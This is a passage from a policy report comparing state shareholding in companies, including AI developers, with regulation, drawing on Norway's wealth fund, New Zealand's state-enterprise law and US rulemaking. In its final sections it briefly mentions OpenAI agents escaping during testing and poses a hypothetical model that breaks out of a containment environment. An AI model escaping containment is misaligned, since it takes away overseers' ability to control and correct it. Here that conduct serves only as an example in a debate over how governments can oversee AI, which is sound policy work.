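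Nobody appears to have published a comparison of inspections and penalties at the part-owned companies, before and after the government invested, with those at their competitors. The first of these deals dates from the summer of 2025, and many investigations take longer than the time that has passed since. A researcher would also have to assemble the list of holdings, because no agency keeps a complete one. Even then, the records would not show the case that worries Strada most, in which an official decides never to open an investigation.

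## Can published voting records and ownership policies close the gap?

Published voting records and ownership policies close a small part of the gap, because officials can influence a company without casting a vote. Norway's wealth fund publishes most of its votes five days before a shareholder meeting and explains those that go against the board. It also published its full reasons for selling a company's shares on ethical grounds until parliament suspended those rules in November 2025. New Zealand's law covers instructions instead of votes. Ministers can give state-owned companies binding directions on certain subjects, but only in writing, and parliament receives a copy.

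### How Norway's fund votes

The Government Pension Fund Global invests Norway's oil and gas revenue abroad and is worth about $2.3 trillion. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The central bank manages the fund through a division called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), under a mandate from the finance ministry.

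NBIM voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025, according to IPE (2026), a news service for pension investors. It supports the company by default but may vote against boards that fall short of its public guidelines. In *Our voting records*, NBIM promises to publish its votes five days before each meeting "where practicable". Anyone can look up its votes back to 2013 and its explanations of votes against boards back to April 2020. NBIM chose to publish this information. When it began explaining its votes against boards, its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, told Reuters that companies and the public needed to understand why it sometimes voted that way.

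NBIM's explanations for its votes are short. In one recent entry, it voted against management because shareholders should be able to elect all board members often, preferably every year. The entry cites the fund's global guidelines and doesn't discuss the company's circumstances. An American agency that issues a rule must respond to every significant objection, but it would be unreasonable to expect that of an investor that votes at almost 11,000 meetings a year.

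NBIM also warns that it may change a vote without notice. It lends shares to other investors, so it may cast far fewer votes than its published holding suggests. A reader can therefore learn how the fund voted without learning how many shares it voted.

Even so, the record is useful. In 2025 the fund backed 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability, down from 160 the year before, and its manager said markets had become even more polarised on green issues. A campaigner who doubts that explanation can go through the votes one by one, but nobody can review the calls American officials make to US Steel in the same way.

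Early publication also seems to affect how other investors vote. Olsen (2024), an analyst at the Norwegian investment firm Storebrand, cites a study from the European Corporate Governance Institute as evidence that the fund's early disclosures can rally votes for change. In 2024, Storebrand began publishing its own votes five days ahead, partly to maximise its influence on other shareholders. NBIM says in its notice that its disclosure "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders", but if the study is right, it influences them anyway. Publishing votes in advance may therefore make a state shareholder more powerful as well as more open.

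### The ethics rules Norway suspended

An investor can also put pressure on a company by selling its shares. From 2004 Norway's wealth fund had unusually open rules for selling on ethical grounds. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies for involvement in serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption and similar conduct. It sent its recommendations to the central bank's board, which made the final decision and usually agreed. Once the fund had sold its shares, the council published its full recommendation, often the result of months or years of investigation, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* describes the council's work as a guide for hundreds of other investors.

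In some ways this system came close to what a regulator owes the public. The criteria were public, an independent body wrote down its reasons, and outsiders could compare the advice with the decision. But they could do so only after the sale, and the published recommendations left out many companies the fund had decided to keep.

In the summer of 2025 the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. Weeks later the Norwegian parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend the fund's ethical guidelines, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The government denied that it feared upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half its assets. IPE gave another reason for the suspension, that the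 old rules might force the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings. Ten companies, most of them American technology giants, make up more than a fifth of the value of its shares.

The government appointed a nine-member committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to review the rules. The committee reported on October 15, 2026.

| | Before November 2025 | Interim rules since then | Committee's proposal |
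|---|---|---|---|
| What the council does | Recommends exclusion or observation | Informs the bank about companies, with no advice on exclusion | Assesses the risk, with no advice on what to do about it |
| What the bank does | Decides whether to exclude | Follows up through its ordinary work as a shareholder | Usually tries to influence the company first, and can exclude it later |
| What the public sees | The council's full recommendation, after a sale | No risk assessments, only recommendations to lift earlier decisions | Which companies the fund excludes, and why |

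The interim rules moved the fund's response from a public list to private conversations. The Council on Ethics says in *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* that it will send the bank a risk assessment in cases where it would once have recommended observation or exclusion, but will not publish the assessment. By mid-October 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments under the new rules. Officials may have privately pressed many companies during that time, or very few.

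Defenders of the suspension have a serious argument. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that other countries may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react. IPE reported that leading Norwegian academics welcomed the decision. But Svein Richard Brandtzæg, the council's chair, argues that its open and predictable procedure kept politics out. He said in late October that he would resign if the government adopted the committee's proposals, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026).

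Brandtzæg's argument is stronger on accountability. A decision to keep a company's shares can be as political as a decision to sell them, and under the interim rules outsiders can't see the advice the bank received. The committee's proposal would restore published reasons for exclusions but, as NHH describes it, would not extend this to cases where the bank keeps a company that the council considers too risky.

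Parliament at least made the change publicly. Critics knew what they were losing, and they can respond to the committee's report in a public consultation. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the left-wing parties have attacked the report, especially its proposal to let the fund buy shares in some nuclear weapons producers from allied countries. Labour needs two of those parties to pass its budget, according to the same article. The finance ministry is expected to propose new rules in the spring of 2027, and parliament will probably vote in the middle of that year, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. The interim rules stay in force until then.

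### Companies the Norwegian state owns directly

The fund invests only abroad. At home, Norway owns all or part of about 70 companies through its ministries, including 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor and 54 per cent of the telecoms company Telenor. The government sets out a separate ownership policy for these companies in a white paper to parliament, explaining why the state owns each company and whether the company should aim for the highest return or for a public goal.

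The policy also covers the regular meetings that ministries hold with the companies between shareholder meetings. It treats what officials say there as views for the board to consider. If the state wants to bind a company, it has to use the general meeting. The rule is sensible, but the board will know that the ministry offering a view controls most of the votes.

A government can push out a company's chairman without a formal vote. In 2015, state-controlled Telenor part-owned VimpelCom, a telecoms company under investigation for bribery in Uzbekistan. Norway's trade minister, Monica Mæland, announced that she no longer had confidence in Telenor's chairman, Svein Aaser, and he resigned. The public learned why because she chose to explain herself. If she had told him privately, he could have left just as quickly, and a record of the state's votes would not have shown her role.

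### New Zealand's written directions

Ministers own all the shares in New Zealand's state enterprises, so they have little reason to hold a contested vote. The *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* instead regulates how ministers give orders to the enterprises.

Each company's board writes a yearly statement of corporate intent, which sets out its objectives, the scope of its activities, its performance targets and its dividend policy for three years. The board must run the company in line with this statement. It sends ministers a draft at least a month before the financial year begins and must consider their comments. If ministers still disagree, section 13 lets them order the board to add or remove provisions, or fix the dividend. They must:

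1. have regard to the Act's principles, which make running a successful business the main objective;
2. consult the board;
3. give the order by written notice;
4. lay a copy before parliament within 12 sitting days.

The notice legally binds the board but a phone call does not, so a board that dislikes an oral request can ask the minister to put it in writing, which would make it public. Voting records offer nothing similar, because a notice reveals the instruction even if no one ever votes. If the same rule had applied to US Steel, its chief executive could have asked Howard Lutnick for a notice instead of accepting a warning by phone.

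Under Section 7, if the government wants a state enterprise to provide goods or services to anyone, it must sign an agreement and pay all or part of the price. The Indian government's pressure on Coal India to sell cheap coal created a subsidy that appeared in no budget. In New Zealand, a similar arrangement should produce a contract and a payment that parliament and the Auditor-General, who audits these companies, can trace.

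The Act still gives ministers several ways to influence a company out of public view. They don't have to publish their comments on a draft statement, and if the board accepts those comments, they don't need to issue a formal direction. A year without any section 13 notices might mean that ministers left a company alone or that it did everything they suggested. After consulting the board, ministers can also demand almost any information about a company's affairs without telling parliament. They also appoint the directors, as Te Ara's *State-owned Enterprises Act* explains, so a director who insists on written notices may soon be replaced.

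Parliament also hears of a direction only after it has taken effect. Twelve sitting days can easily take more than a month, since parliament doesn't sit every day. Members can question the ministers, whom the Act makes responsible to parliament, but no one has a right to object beforehand. Section 13 also doesn't require the notice to give reasons.

The Act was written for companies with no private owners. When New Zealand part-privatised three power companies, it removed them from both the Act and the freedom-of-information law. Outside investors would be unlikely to want a minister to have the power to rewrite a listed company's objectives. But the government could have given up its power to direct the companies and kept a duty to publish whatever it asked of them.

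### What the international standards require

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first published its guidelines on state-owned enterprises in 2005 and last updated them in 2024. Under the guidelines, a government should publish an ownership policy that explains why it owns companies and how it will act as an owner. It should let the companies run their own operations, avoid changing their objectives out of public view, and keep its work as an owner separate from its work as a regulator. It should also vote at shareholder meetings, choose directors through a transparent process, and publish a yearly report on its whole portfolio.

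The OECD guidelines are recommendations, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty beyond criticism. The OECD checks compliance partly through surveys that governments fill in themselves. The United States is a member but doesn't appear to have published an ownership policy for the stakes it has bought since 2025. The guidelines also centre on companies that a state controls, so a holding such as its Intel stake probably falls outside them.

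Sovereign wealth funds have their own voluntary code, the 24 Santiago Principles, which a group of countries with such funds drew up in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments had worried that foreign state funds would invest for political reasons. Under one principle, a fund should disclose its general approach to voting and the main factors behind it, and should use its shareholder rights to protect the financial value of its investments. A fund can meet the disclosure standard with a one-page policy and without publishing any votes, so Norway goes much further than the code requires. Under another principle, a fund should disclose any non-financial considerations that affect its investment decisions. Funds mostly assess their own compliance.

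Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, independently scored funds on about 30 questions covering their structure, governance, transparency and behaviour, and Norway's fund consistently came out at or near the top. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), published before the suspension, fairly described the fund as "highly rated in international transparency rankings". But these scores mainly measure what a fund discloses about itself, such as its accounts, holdings and rules. The interim ethics rules barely affect those disclosures, so a fund could keep most of its score while moving its hardest decisions into private meetings.

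### Influence without a vote

NBIM holds roughly 3,000 meetings with companies in a typical year and reports on them mostly in summary. If a company changes its plans after one of these meetings, the fund has no need to vote against the board, so the published voting record will show the fund's support but not the private pressure that succeeded.

Intel is a more extreme case, because the Commerce Department's promise to vote with the board is entirely public. *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney, 2025) argues that the promise keeps taxpayers silent even though they are the largest shareholder. That is true of their votes, but officials can still phone the chief executive or threaten a tariff. A reader who relied on the voting policy alone would conclude that Washington had no influence over Intel.

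Governments can also rewrite their own policies, or word them so that they never apply to the decisions that matter. The Treasury's promise to vote only on core matters at General Motors took effect after its officials had reshaped the company. NBIM chose to publish its votes in advance and could choose to stop. Norway's ethics rules had lasted two decades and had broad political support, but parliament set them aside within weeks of a diplomatic row. A statutory rule is harder to drop than a voluntary practice, mainly because dropping it takes a public vote.

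The Norwegian case is good evidence that publication does change behaviour, though. Other investors copied the exclusions, other shareholders seem to have followed the votes, and foreign officials objected to the published reasons. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, told Reuters that publishing the reasons for divestments posed dilemmas. He would have had less cause to worry if the reasons had no effect. The publicity also gave the government an incentive to stop publishing, so a disclosure duty is most likely to come under attack when it is working.

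New Zealand's approach could be extended to part-owned companies and golden shares. A law could say that an official's request to such a company has no force until the official puts it in writing. It could also require the government to publish the request within a few weeks, or give it to a legislative committee in confidence if it concerns security. This would help a board that wants to refuse, but it would do much less for a company that depends on the same officials for licences and contracts and would rather comply quietly. The Commerce Department's warning to Intel became public only because the company had kept minutes and a shareholder demanded them. A law could therefore also require the company to log what officials ask for and give the log to the government's auditors.

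## Is public procedure worth the time it takes?

Public procedure is usually worth the time when officials set duties that will last for years, but not when they have to stop something within days. American law allows for this difference, and between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about a third of their major rules without asking for comments first. A major rule that goes through the full process can take four years, while the length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. This gap is a good reason to write AI rules faster and differently, but a weaker reason for governments to buy shares, because much of the speed of a shareholder's veto comes from acting without a statute rather than from skipping a comment period.

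### The case for less procedure

*The Procedure Fetish*, by the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019), argues that American administrative law makes it too hard for the government to act. Every procedure takes staff time, and although most look reasonable on their own, together they take up the attention of the same few managers. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election may remove the officials who wanted the rule. The White House office that reviews regulations had about four dozen staff to check between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. About one in three court challenges to agency decisions succeeds on at least one ground, and agencies that expect a lawsuit may soften a rule in advance or spend extra time making it easier to defend.

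These burdens fall mainly on agencies that act, because an agency that does nothing rarely has to justify itself to a judge. Bagley says the state will be too slow to address the risks of new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

He also doubts that procedure protects agencies from industry influence, since companies can best afford to take part. Before regulators proposed the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93 per cent of contacts with the agencies. In a study of the EPA, industry groups had 170 times as many early meetings, letters and phone calls with the agency as public interest groups.

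Bagley wrote for fellow progressives, and "abundance" liberals such as the journalist Ezra Klein have since taken up his argument, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, replied that the Administrative Procedure Act should determine which procedures bind agencies. That would remove much of the delay, because courts, not the Act, created the duty to answer every important comment.

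Bagley argues for letting agencies use the powers Congress gave them with fewer obstacles, not for deals. He accepts that procedures bring benefits, and he admits there is little good evidence on how most of them affect the balance between efficiency, rights and accountability. His evidence on industry influence is also a problem for state shareholding, because a company that negotiates with officials in private is often the only outsider involved.

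Defenders of deals also argue that emergencies can leave too little time for public procedure. When nine banks accepted government capital on one day in October 2008, a comment period would have been useless. But even *Tools of Statecraft*, the *Harvard Law Review* comment that defends the US Steel golden share for its flexibility, concedes that such shares may only rarely be the right solution, partly because flexibility may not suit the most serious risks. A dangerous AI model could well pose such a risk.

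### Four years and twelve doublings

Measurements of AI progress help test the claim that AI rules are out of date by the time agencies issue them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time for this length at roughly four months. *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

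GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules on subjects such as health, safety and the environment. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it doubles 12 times in four years, which multiplies it by 4,096. If models could do one-hour tasks when an agency started work on a rule, their successors could do tasks of about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, when the final rule came out.

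GAO warned that the 16 rules it studied did not represent all rules, and other estimates are lower. The campaign group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda (Legal Planet, *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, 2016). Rules with an extra early round of consultation took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one (Public Citizen, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*), though agencies may choose that step for their hardest rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, which includes some rules that agencies issued immediately.

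| Time from start to final rule | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (a 60-day comment period and a 30-day wait) | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 13 months | 3.25 | About 10 times |
| 2.5 years | 7.5 | About 180 times |
| 4 years | 12 | About 4,100 times |

The estimates differ partly because researchers start counting at different points. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee concluded that rule-making takes "remarkably little time", but they counted only from the published draft to the final rule, as The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency* explains. Bagley objects that they studied everyday rules, while the complaints about delay concern expensive ones. A safety rule for AI developers would probably be expensive.

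The last row is not a forecast. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can yet check a figure of 4,100 hours. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, and at that rate task length would grow a little more than a hundredfold in four years. Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model might get much better at long programming jobs without becoming more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon, or the other way round.

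A rule that names a particular test and pass mark could be useless before it takes effect. A rule can last through many doublings if it instead requires developers to test each new model, report the results and hold back any model that fails, and if the agency can update the test without starting again. California's SB 53 works partly this way, because it penalises developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. But even a rule that lasts protects nobody while the agency is still drafting it, and I think four years is too long more because of this delay than because the rule may be out of date.

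A fair comparison also has to separate the time it takes to get a power from the time it takes to use it. The US government could block the Granite City closure quickly because it already had the golden share. It got that share in June 2025, 18 months after Nippon Steel announced its offer and about two months after Trump reopened the review. The Intel deal was much faster, coming four days after a Commerce official told the company not to treat the talks as a negotiation. Regulators can also act quickly once they have a power. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, with an emergency order that gave its reasons.

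### What the time buys

The best evidence that public comments improve decisions comes from rules that agencies issued before asking for comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that when agencies responded to those comments, they often improved the rules. This is GAO's judgement as an auditor reading the texts, and it did not measure whether the revised rules worked better in practice.

Outside knowledge probably matters more for AI than for most subjects. Many of the people who find ways around a model's safeguards work for neither the government nor the developer. An agency that publishes a draft test gives them a chance to show how a model could pass it and still be dangerous. Officials who settle the test privately with the company may never hear from them. If the Treasury had taken public comment on its plans for General Motors, car dealers would certainly have asked whether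 the company needed to close dealerships as fast as the Treasury wanted.

Having to give reasons also makes bad ones easier to spot, such as the government's claim, later dropped, about Anthropic's access to its models. It is harder to show that the prospect of review deters abuse, because an official who decides against making a threat leaves no record. Bagley could answer that review also deters good rules, and that these leave no record either. Nobody seems to have compared the size of the two effects.

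A general rule also protects the company it restrains, because its competitors face the same test. If the government owns part of only one developer, the others worry that officials will be stricter with them. All of these companies can cite a published rule in court.

### Good results and fair process

People may accept a public body's authority because it gets good results or because it decides fairly, and a body can do one without the other. An official who blocks a dangerous model with a phone call may get the right result through a poor process, and a careful two-year consultation may produce a useless test.

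Bagley thinks lawyers exaggerate the importance of process. In his view, an agency's legitimacy comes from being seen as "capable, informed, prompt, responsive, and fair", and formal procedure helps with only some of that. His main example is the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without notice and comment. In a 2018 survey, 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 per cent unfavourably. The public also has high confidence in the armed forces, which are exempt from much administrative procedure.

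These examples show that a body can be popular without notice and comment, but they don't show that process is unimportant. The Federal Reserve is exempt from the usual procedures, but it still explains its decisions by publishing a statement after each meeting on interest rates and having its chair take questions from reporters. Bagley also cites the police, whom 57 per cent of Americans trusted in 2017, but he acknowledges that their legitimacy is weaker in minority communities.

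Experiments offer more direct evidence. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) gave students a work target and let some comment before it was set, some afterwards and some not at all. Students who could comment beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who could comment only afterwards still thought it fairer than those who could not comment. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht and colleagues, 2014) asked people to judge fictional decisions about schools. People were more willing to accept decisions made behind closed doors when officials carefully justified them afterwards. Full openness gained more acceptance than this only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal.

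Other experiments suggest that these effects are modest. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) found across many experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. A developer's investors would probably dislike a delay even if the government explained it politely.

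The closest evidence on AI concerns decisions that governments make with algorithms. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how people react to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, but the effects differed between the two situations. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people accept a delay to an AI model more readily when a rule causes it than when a shareholder's veto does.

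Aiming for acceptance is also risky. The students in the 1990 experiment felt better treated even when their comments came too late to change anything, so an agency could win acceptance with a consultation it ignores. Catching errors and abuse is therefore a better reason for procedure than making people content.

### Acting first and explaining later

American agencies have several ways to act before they consult. The most common is the "good cause" exception. Agencies issued 568 major rules from 2003 to 2010, about 35 per cent of them without a proposal that the public could comment on. They cited good cause for 77 per cent of those issued without a proposal. Many of these rules did not respond to emergencies, since an agency may also claim good cause when Congress has set a tight deadline or when a rule only corrects a technical error.

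An agency can issue an interim final rule, which generally takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards, but agencies don't always respond to those comments. GAO closely studied 123 major rules issued without a prior proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them and had not responded on 26 of those by mid-2012. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" under the 2010 health care law and drew 4,627 comments. Agencies have no legal duty to answer comments on such rules, and the White House budget office disagreed with GAO that new guidance would bring substantial benefits.

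An expiry date gives the agency a stronger reason to return to the subject. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, can issue an emergency standard when workers face grave danger, and is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA takes an average of 12 years to complete an economically significant rule, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. In 2021 it issued an emergency standard on Covid vaccination and testing at large employers about eight weeks after President Biden announced the plan. A federal appeals court halted the standard the next day, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022 because OSHA probably lacked the authority to issue it. This is good evidence that a slow agency can act quickly and that courts can respond just as quickly.

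Officials could also decide first and publish their reasons later, which fits the finding about schools, but they might then invent those reasons after the decision. American courts normally judge an agency on the reasons it had when it acted, and the Pentagon wrote its memorandum on Anthropic largely after the fact. Agencies could avoid most of this problem by writing a short note on the day of the decision and publishing it within a few weeks. Belgium's veto over its gas pipelines came with a similar duty.

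### Where shares are still faster

Each of these shortcuts needs authority from a statute. Good cause excuses an agency from asking for comments, but it can't give the agency a power that Congress has withheld, as OSHA learned. An agency that wanted to make every AI developer submit its models for testing immediately would struggle to find the authority. A government with a veto in a shareholder agreement wouldn't need to find it, because the company has already consented. This is the clearest advantage of ownership, and it would shrink considerably if Congress gave a regulator emergency powers over AI models.

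As a shareholder, a government can also act on problems inside a company that a rule on releases would miss, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing. A director appointed by the government who heard about suspicious activity in a test could raise it with the board the same day, although directors don't usually hear about individual tests. A rule requiring developers to report incidents promptly could give a regulator similar warning, but somebody has to write it first.

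Finally, a shareholder can keep a decision quiet, which is useful if an announcement would alert attackers to a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. An agency can usually avoid alerting them by publishing the order without the technical details. The shareholder has an advantage only when the order's existence would reveal the flaw, and the need for secrecy ends once the company fixes it.

An official can lift a veto as quickly as he imposed it, without telling anyone, whereas an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal a rule. Bagley points out that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules without following procedure. An agency can still stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, but outsiders can at least see that the rule exists and ask why the agency isn't enforcing it.

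## What would this mean for controlling AI safety through ownership?

Owning part of an AI developer could let officials stop a dangerous model quickly. But under the main American proposals, the public would learn little about how officials used that power, and even less about when they chose not to use it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company, and OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. As of early December 2026, neither idea has become law or a signed deal. Sanders's fund would need an act of Congress and OpenAI's plan might too, so ownership loses much of its appeal as a quick route to safety. Congress could instead license AI models directly, as another bill from Sanders proposes.

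### Half of every large AI company

In a video in early June, Sanders proposed that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares to his proposed fund, which would give the public equal board seats and the power to block decisions (Fortune, 2026). He introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18. In a press release, he argued that the future of AI "must not be decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

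The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class, and the Treasury would get a matching share of any later issue. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

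A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares. The president would choose four commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. The Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection depends on the Supreme Court continuing to let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials, and Strada expected the Court to stop allowing such limits.

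The fund would hold half of the votes, but because some shareholders usually don't vote, it would often have a majority of the votes cast. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At many companies that could mean most of the board, which is more than the equal seats Sanders first described.

The bill would also require the fund's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for advancing those goals at investors' expense, for example by delaying a profitable model. However, the bill doesn't rank the goals, so a director who held back a model because it was dangerous and one who released it to protect jobs could both claim to be following the law.

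The bill might even weaken an existing safeguard at OpenAI. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission on safety questions, but the fund's directors could weigh all five goals, whatever the company's charter requires. Only the nonprofit parent now appoints the board, but if that right belongs to a class of shares, the Treasury would receive half of that class. The rule on splitting off AI businesses also bars an AI company from having an owner that is in any other business, and a court would have to decide whether a charity's other work counts as one.

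The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes at least quarterly, but not its reasons. It would also publish a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company had done there. But the bill forbids commissioners to sit on those boards so, read literally, the report would cover nobody. The report would also leave out significant information that the company had not made public.

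The bill has no clause on public comment, freedom of information or court review of the commission's votes, so the general statutes would apply. The Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for public property would probably excuse the commission from seeking public comment. The Freedom of Information Act would cover its records but not the companies'. The Government in the Sunshine Act covers agencies led by a group of Senate-confirmed presidential appointees, so the commission would probably have to meet in public, though it could close a meeting to protect trade secrets.

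A fund that owned half of every developer could in theory impose the same safety standard on all of them, which a golden share in one company can't do. But the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate their competitive conduct. Requiring every developer to run the same containment test might be allowed, but making two rivals delay their releases at the same time would be much riskier legally, even if both models had failed the test.

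Critics object to having government directors at all. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that they would create perverse incentives and that the tax would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, according to CBS News, but unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. If it passed, Trump could veto it. He has called public stakes in AI giants "a beautiful thing", but that falls well short of supporting a compulsory 50 per cent stake.

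### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI's own idea is much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that each leading American developer put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, reported that the talks were "conceptual", that it was unclear whether other companies would agree, and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the plan only as a proposal reported in July.

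The reports don't mention voting rights, board seats or vetoes. Ordinary shares would give the government almost no say over safety at OpenAI, because the nonprofit chooses the directors. To influence safety, the government would need extra rights in a contract, such as a veto over releases. It could also end up with less freedom than an ordinary investor, as the Commerce Department did when it promised to vote with Intel's board.

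The timing of the talks is another reason for caution, because US scrutiny had recently held up models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, a stake could help OpenAI secure good relations with the administration. If a company gives the government shares in the hope of easier treatment, the government might end up with less control over safety than it had without them. OpenAI's nonprofit wrote in May of giving people "a stake and a voice", but OpenAI has so far given a figure only for the stake.

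### A licence instead of a stake

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does not involve government ownership. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. It would also stop advanced AI development until a new federal department had set up rules and a model review process. The department would monitor models at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of capabilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

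Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

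The summary doesn't describe the department's procedures, but the Administrative Procedure Act would apply by default. The department would then have to take public comment on its rules, decide applications within a reasonable time and normally explain refusals.

The ban and the pause are far more drastic than anything in the fund bill, and the Los Angeles Times considered even that bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But Congress could require approval for releases without banning superintelligence or pausing development. A licensing law would also apply the same test to every developer, without raising the fund bill's concern about coordination among competitors.

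### One 60-day hold, five ways

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week, but in a containment test the model broke out of a closed computer environment in three of 20 attempts. Officials want a 60-day hold while the company fixes the problem.

A regulator with emergency powers would send the company an order that gave reasons and an end date. The company could ask a court to suspend the order. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish final orders in individual cases, although they can black out sensitive details. No federal agency has a general power of this kind over AI models. The closest example is the export control directive that, as Avcioglu reported, led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Export controls have fewer procedural safeguards than ordinary orders.

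Officials with a golden share could withhold their consent to the release. Unless the agreement sets a limit, the hold would last until they changed their minds.

A state-appointed director on a board of nine would need four allies to win a vote. The director could argue that an escaped model might ruin the company. If the board agreed, the hold would officially be the company's decision, not the government's. A director who lost the argument would usually have to keep quiet about it, because directors owe their company confidentiality.

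A public fund could hardly impose the hold through a shareholder vote. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and the model would be out by then. Shareholders also don't normally vote on releases. Sanders's fund would have to act through its directors, who could order the hold the same day if they had a majority of the board. The quarterly record covers how the fund votes its shares, so it would not show what those directors did.

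To get a voluntary hold, an official would phone the company and ask for one, much as the government did over GPT-5.6. The official could remind the company of its promises. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of technology it could not operate safely, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But the company would decide whether the promise applied, and could end the hold at any time.

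| Route | Who is told? | Who gets reasons? | Who can see the record? | Who can sue? | Who answers to Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's order | The company and the public | The company, the court and, in part, the public | The court, and the public with exemptions | The company, and others with a concrete injury | The head of the agency |
| Golden share held by a department | The company, and investors if it is listed and the hold is material | Nobody, unless the contract requires it | The company and officials, with limited public access to the department's files | The company, with difficulty | The department's secretary |
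| State-appointed director | The board, and perhaps investors | The board | The board, and shareholders who win access to the minutes | Shareholders, against the directors | The official who appointed the director, but only for the appointment |
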